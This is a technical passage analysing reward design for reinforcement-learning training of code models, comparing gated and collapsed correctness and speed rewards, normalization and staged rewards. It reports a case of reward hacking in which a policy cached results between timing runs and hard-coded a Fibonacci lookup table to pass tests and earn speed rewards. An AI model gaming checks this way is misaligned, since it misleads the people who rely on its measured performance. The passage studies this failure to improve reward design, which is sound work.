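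A weighted sum can even increase the share of very slow programs. Chambon and colleagues cite Afterburner, an earlier system that sums rewards for format, correctness and efficiency, and improves existing programs over several rounds. Its solutions became more efficient overall, but the share slower than every human reference rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

The gains are smaller on other problems. On LiveCodeBench, success rates were lower with the collapsed reward than after training on the original tests, at 53.9% versus 56.4% for CWM and 40.6% versus 44.2% for Qwen. When Chambon and colleagues compared the median correct program from each pair of policies, CWM's was faster with the collapsed reward in 82.9% of comparisons. Much of that advantage came from better tests, because CWM trained on the new tests without a speed reward already won 69.3% of comparisons.

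### Should a slow program count as a failure?

If all the answers are equally long, a program's advantage in this version of GRPO is its reward minus the group's average reward. The table gives the advantages for three groups of four programs.

| Programs in the group | Reward | Correct, fast | Correct, slow | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast, one slow, two wrong | Collapsed | +1.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
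| One fast, one slow, two wrong | Two-gate | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| One slow, three wrong | Collapsed | – | 0 | 0 |
| One slow, three wrong | Two-gate | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Two fast, two slow | Collapsed | +1.00 | −1.00 | – |
| Two fast, two slow | Two-gate | +0.50 | −0.50 | – |

If the group contains a fast program, the collapsed reward pushes the policy away from slow solutions, while the two-gate reward may still reinforce them. But if no program is fast enough, the collapsed reward gives the policy no training signal, even if one is correct. At the start of training, about 40% to 50% of Qwen's groups gave no signal under binary rewards of this kind.

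The results fit this account. Repeated training runs suggest that a gap of less than about 2 points in the fastest-half column could be chance. The collapsed reward leads the binary two-gate reward by 1.5 points for Qwen and 2.2 for CWM. When the team defined "fast enough" by time limits instead of ranks, the collapsed reward's lead was 3.1 and 1.9 points. Its speed advantage is consistent but small, and neither reward is consistently better for correctness.

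The trade-off is clearer in a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Its two-gate reward divided speed scores into a few levels instead of two.

| Training reward, Qwen 32B | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only, original tests | 54.8 | 21.1 | 9.4 |
| Tests only, including the new ones | 60.0 | 28.7 | 14.2 |
| Two-gate, several levels | 59.6 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
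| Collapsed | 55.7 | 39.6 | 24.2 |

Chambon and colleagues say the collapsed reward slightly improves this model's correctness. That is true compared with training on the original tests, but correctness falls by 4.3 points compared with training on the new tests, which the collapsed reward also uses. The two-gate reward loses almost no correctness and keeps about 70% of the collapsed reward's gain in the fastest-half column. It seems the better choice for this model unless speed matters a great deal.

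The strictness of the speed requirement also matters. Accepting the fastest 80% instead of the fastest 30% left the smaller Qwen's correctness unchanged at 46.2% but reduced the fastest-half figure from 31.3% to 22.9%. Some stricter rules lowered correctness. One set a separate deadline for each test, based on how quickly people's programs had finished that test. After 5,000 steps, 31% to 36% of Qwen's programs were correct under this rule, compared with 41% under the top-30% rule. The best times on different tests may come from different programs, in which case a single program might not be able to meet every deadline.

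### Why a finer speed score did worse

Replacing the binary speed score with a continuous one lowered Qwen's fastest-half figure from 29.8% to 24.3%. Chambon and colleagues think rounding the scores into levels removes some of the timing noise before it reaches the policy.

The size of the reward difference may also matter. In the example above, the fast and slow programs' rewards differ by 2 with the collapsed reward, 1 with the binary two-gate reward and 0.7 with the continuous one. The team also tried narrower continuous ranges for correct programs, from 0.33 to 1 and from 0.5 to 1, which shrink the difference to 0.47 and 0.35. The fastest-half figures fall in the same order, at 31.3%, 29.8%, 24.3%, 21.9% and 21.4%. Because this version of GRPO doesn't rescale rewards within a group, a smaller difference means a weaker push toward speed. Tripling the continuous speed score while keeping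 the noise would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Even with a correctness gate, the speed score also needs to be comparable across problems. The team tried rewarding correct programs according to their average running time in seconds on the large tests. Qwen reached 21.7% in the fastest half, barely above the 20.6% from tests alone, and its correctness fell from 46.9% to 43.1%. One second may be excellent on one problem and poor on another, which ranking against human solutions accounts for.

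### Scoring correct programs against each other

Many problems have no collection of human solutions to rank against. The reward in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* compares the policy's own correct programs with one another instead. A program that fails a test gets 0, an answer without the required function gets −0.5, and one in the wrong format gets −1.5. Correct programs get between 1 and 2, depending on the logarithm of the number of processor instructions:

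```
C      = -ln(number of instructions)
top    = min(2, 1 + C of fastest - C of slowest)

reward = 1 + (top - 1) × (C - C of slowest)
                       / (C of fastest - C of slowest)
```

If three correct programs use 1 million, 7 million and 50 million instructions, they get rewards of 2, 1.5 and 1. If there are only two and one uses 10% fewer instructions than the other, they get 1.11 and 1, so a small improvement earns a small bonus. For the four programs from the exercise, this reward works like a two-gate reward in which passing the tests is worth at least as much as any gain in speed. Its weakness is that it compares correct programs only with each other, so if they all use the same poor algorithm, the least wasteful still gets the highest reward.

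The same work shows that learning from speed alone need not destroy correctness. It also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better program in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. Some pairs contained a correct program and a wrong one, and others contained two correct programs of different speeds. Training on speed pairs alone left success on Mercury, a benchmark of LeetCode problems, almost unchanged (77.2% before, 77.3% after), while training on correctness pairs alone raised it to 87.1%. In contrast, the success rate of Chambon and colleagues' speed-only policy fell to zero. The two experiments differ in training method and also in the programs they compare, because a DPO speed pair never contains a wrong program.

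However, a correctness gate only rules out the faults its tests detect. In this work, the policy learned to store results between timing runs, so later runs had almost nothing to compute. For a Fibonacci problem, it wrote a program that looked up answers in a table instead of calculating them. Both programs passed the tests and earned high speed scores. Running each measurement in a fresh process would prevent the reuse of stored results, and testing on larger hidden inputs would reveal the table.

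### Rewarding progress before the program works

If every program in a group fails, none of these gates gives a higher reward to the one that came closest to passing. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds small rewards for partial progress. Each task in its benchmark supplies a working but slow baseline program to rewrite, and the reward also uses the running time of an expert's version.

```
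wrong program:    -0.05  no code found
                   0.00  does not compile
                   0.05  does not run successfully
                   0.10  gives a wrong result

correct program:  the larger of 0.15 and this sum:
                    share of the gap closed
                    + 0.16 if faster than the baseline
                    + 0.10 if at least as fast as the expert

share of gap closed = (baseline time - program time)
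                    / (baseline time - expert time),
                      limited to the range 0 to 1
```

Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2. A correct program that takes 4 seconds closes three quarters of the gap and gets a reward of 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. One that takes 2 seconds gets 1.26, and one that takes 12 gets 0.15. A wrong program gets at most 0.10, so a correct but slow program scores only slightly above a wrong one. In practice, this reward is close to the collapsed reward when the group also contains a fast program.

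Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the full reward and several simpler ones, and tested each policy on 306 tasks.

| Training reward | Correct (%) | Faster than baseline (%) | As fast as expert (%) | Share of correct programs no faster than baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 26.5 |
| Tests only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 36.6 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
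| Full reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 | 15.0 |
| Without the baseline bonus | 40.5 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Without the expert bonus | 39.9 | 31.0 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| Without rewards for partial progress | 39.5 | 31.0 | 19.0 | 21.5 |

After training on tests alone, 36.6% of the correct programs failed to beat the baseline's speed, compared with 15.0% after training with the full reward. Every reward that included speed reduced this share to 22% or less, so this part of the result doesn't depend on a single run.

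The differences in correctness are harder to believe. Removing a bonus of only 0.10 lowered correctness by almost 15 points, to well below the level reached with tests only. Removing either of the other two components, which do different jobs, had almost the same effect. The run with the full reward may have gone well by chance. Every policy was trained with the same random seed, and Jing and colleagues warn that the results "cannot establish component necessity".

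Tiny improvements also count as successes in the 15.0% figure. The full reward produced 142 correct programs that were faster than the baseline, but only 115 were at least 5% faster, so 31% of its correct programs missed that threshold. In one family of 19 tasks, 18 programs beat the baseline but closed only about 1% of the gap on average. Such programs can earn the whole baseline bonus of 0.16, and because each program ran only once during training, timing noise must sometimes have decided which ones got it. Requiring a 5% improvement for the bonus would avoid most of this.

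The skill carried over weakly to other tasks. On EffiBench-X, a separate benchmark of code efficiency, the trained policy's programs were 3.9% faster than the original model's on problems both solved.

### What normalization does to a combined reward

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can erase the difference between succeeding on one component and succeeding on two. Suppose a program can earn one point for correctness and one for speed. The table shows two groups of two programs, and one program in each group earns no points.

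| Other program in the group | Total rewards | Advantages, total normalized | Advantages, each component normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but slow | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Correct and fast | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

When GRPO normalizes the sum of the correctness and speed rewards, a correct but slow program gets the same advantage as one that is correct and fast. Normalizing the two rewards separately and then adding the results preserves the difference. A developer could then rescale the advantages over the whole batch to keep the updates at a reasonable size.

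When correctness and speed are normalized separately, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any weights applied beforehand, so the weights must be applied afterwards. Separate normalization also lets a wrong program make up for its errors with speed again. For the four programs from the exercise, the normalized correctness scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the normalized speed scores are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the fast but buggy program ties with the correct but slow one. If only correct programs can earn speed credit, the sums become about 2.7, 0.8, −1.7 and −1.7, and both correct programs rank above both wrong ones.

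Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward, and *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency* offers some evidence that this is harmful. It compared GRPO with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the group's other programs but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO raised efficiency more quickly, but its correctness declined later in training. On Mercury, GRPO scored 79.2 for efficiency and 87.5% for correctness, while RLOO scored 76.0 and 89.9%. Rounding the rewards before GRPO used them made correctness much more stable.

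Chambon and colleagues subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, partly so that an isolated timing fluctuation can't dominate an update. In the table, this gives advantages of −0.5 and +0.5 in one group and −1 and +1 in the other, which preserves the difference between the groups without normalizing each component separately. This works because the two components have comparable scales. A maintainability index from 0 to 100 would swamp a correctness score of 0 or 1.

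Dividing by the group's standard deviation can help a staged reward like RLPF's. In a group with one correct but slow program (reward 0.15) and three wrong ones (0.10 each), the rewards differ by only 0.05, but after division the correct program's advantage is +1.73. This clearly reinforces correctness when no program in the group is fast. If the group also includes a fast, correct program, the slow one gets a negative advantage even though it is correct.

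### Adding readability and security

An early reward of this kind combined many more measurements. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) guided a search for better programs with a weighted sum of eight normalized measurements: correctness, running time, instruction count, page faults (a sign of how a program uses memory), code length, the size of the program's syntax tree, and two indices of complexity. The search added the model's own rating of its reasoning to this sum and kept the candidates with the highest totals.

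Yu and colleagues report large gains in correctness and speed, but they used the sum to rank candidates, not to train a policy. A program that immediately returns nothing would do very well on every measurement except correctness. In a search, it would waste a place among the candidates, but rewarding it in training could teach the policy to write such programs unless correctness had enough weight.

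The weighted reward in SecureCodeRL has a similar weakness. A program that fails every test but has no security findings still gets a reward of 0.4, and the easiest way to avoid findings is to write code that does very little. A correctness gate would remove that incentive. No comparison like the one by Chambon and colleagues seems to exist yet for readability or security, so the evidence for gating those rewards comes mainly from the results for speed.

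Ouyang and colleagues compared the static checks used to train DiffuCoder against other rewards that don't run the code, using each reward alone. The similarity reward compares a program's text and structure with those of a reference solution. The table counts a problem as solved only if all three sampled programs passed.

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
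| Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Code has valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Static checks | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |

The large gain from static checks on HumanEval may have little to do with cleaner code. A reward for putting the code where a program can find it reached 65.2%, only 1.9 points less than the static checks. Both figures measure how many programs pass tests, not whether the code became easier to read.

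Similarity worked better on easier problems and static checks on harder ones. But if the reference for the exercise were the slow program, a similarity reward would penalize the fast program for using a different algorithm.

For a policy that already solves many problems, a developer could add the static-check score to the reward only when a program passes the correctness gate. A wrong program would then get no reward for tidy code, and two correct programs could still get different rewards. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

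### Keeping more than one trade-off

A developer can choose the balance between correctness and speed after training, by training several policies with different rewards. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen policies trained with the new tests form a small Pareto front. Training on tests alone produces the most correct programs, the collapsed reward produces the largest number of fast programs, and the two-gate reward falls between them on both measures. A team could keep all three policies and use the collapsed-reward one only where speed is worth the extra failures. Training all three takes three times the compute of training one, and each run at this size took 32 machines about a day and a half.

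Combining finished policies might take less compute. Chambon and colleagues, citing Zheng and others, suggest that mixing the weights of a policy trained for correctness with those of one trained for speed could approximate training on both. A developer could then vary the proportions to produce a range of policies from two training runs. But a policy trained on speed alone, like the one that fell to zero, would be a poor choice for mixing, so the faster policy should come from a gated reward. Mixing also risks losing what each policy learned, as averaging the weights of the Themis specialists lost much of what each had learned.
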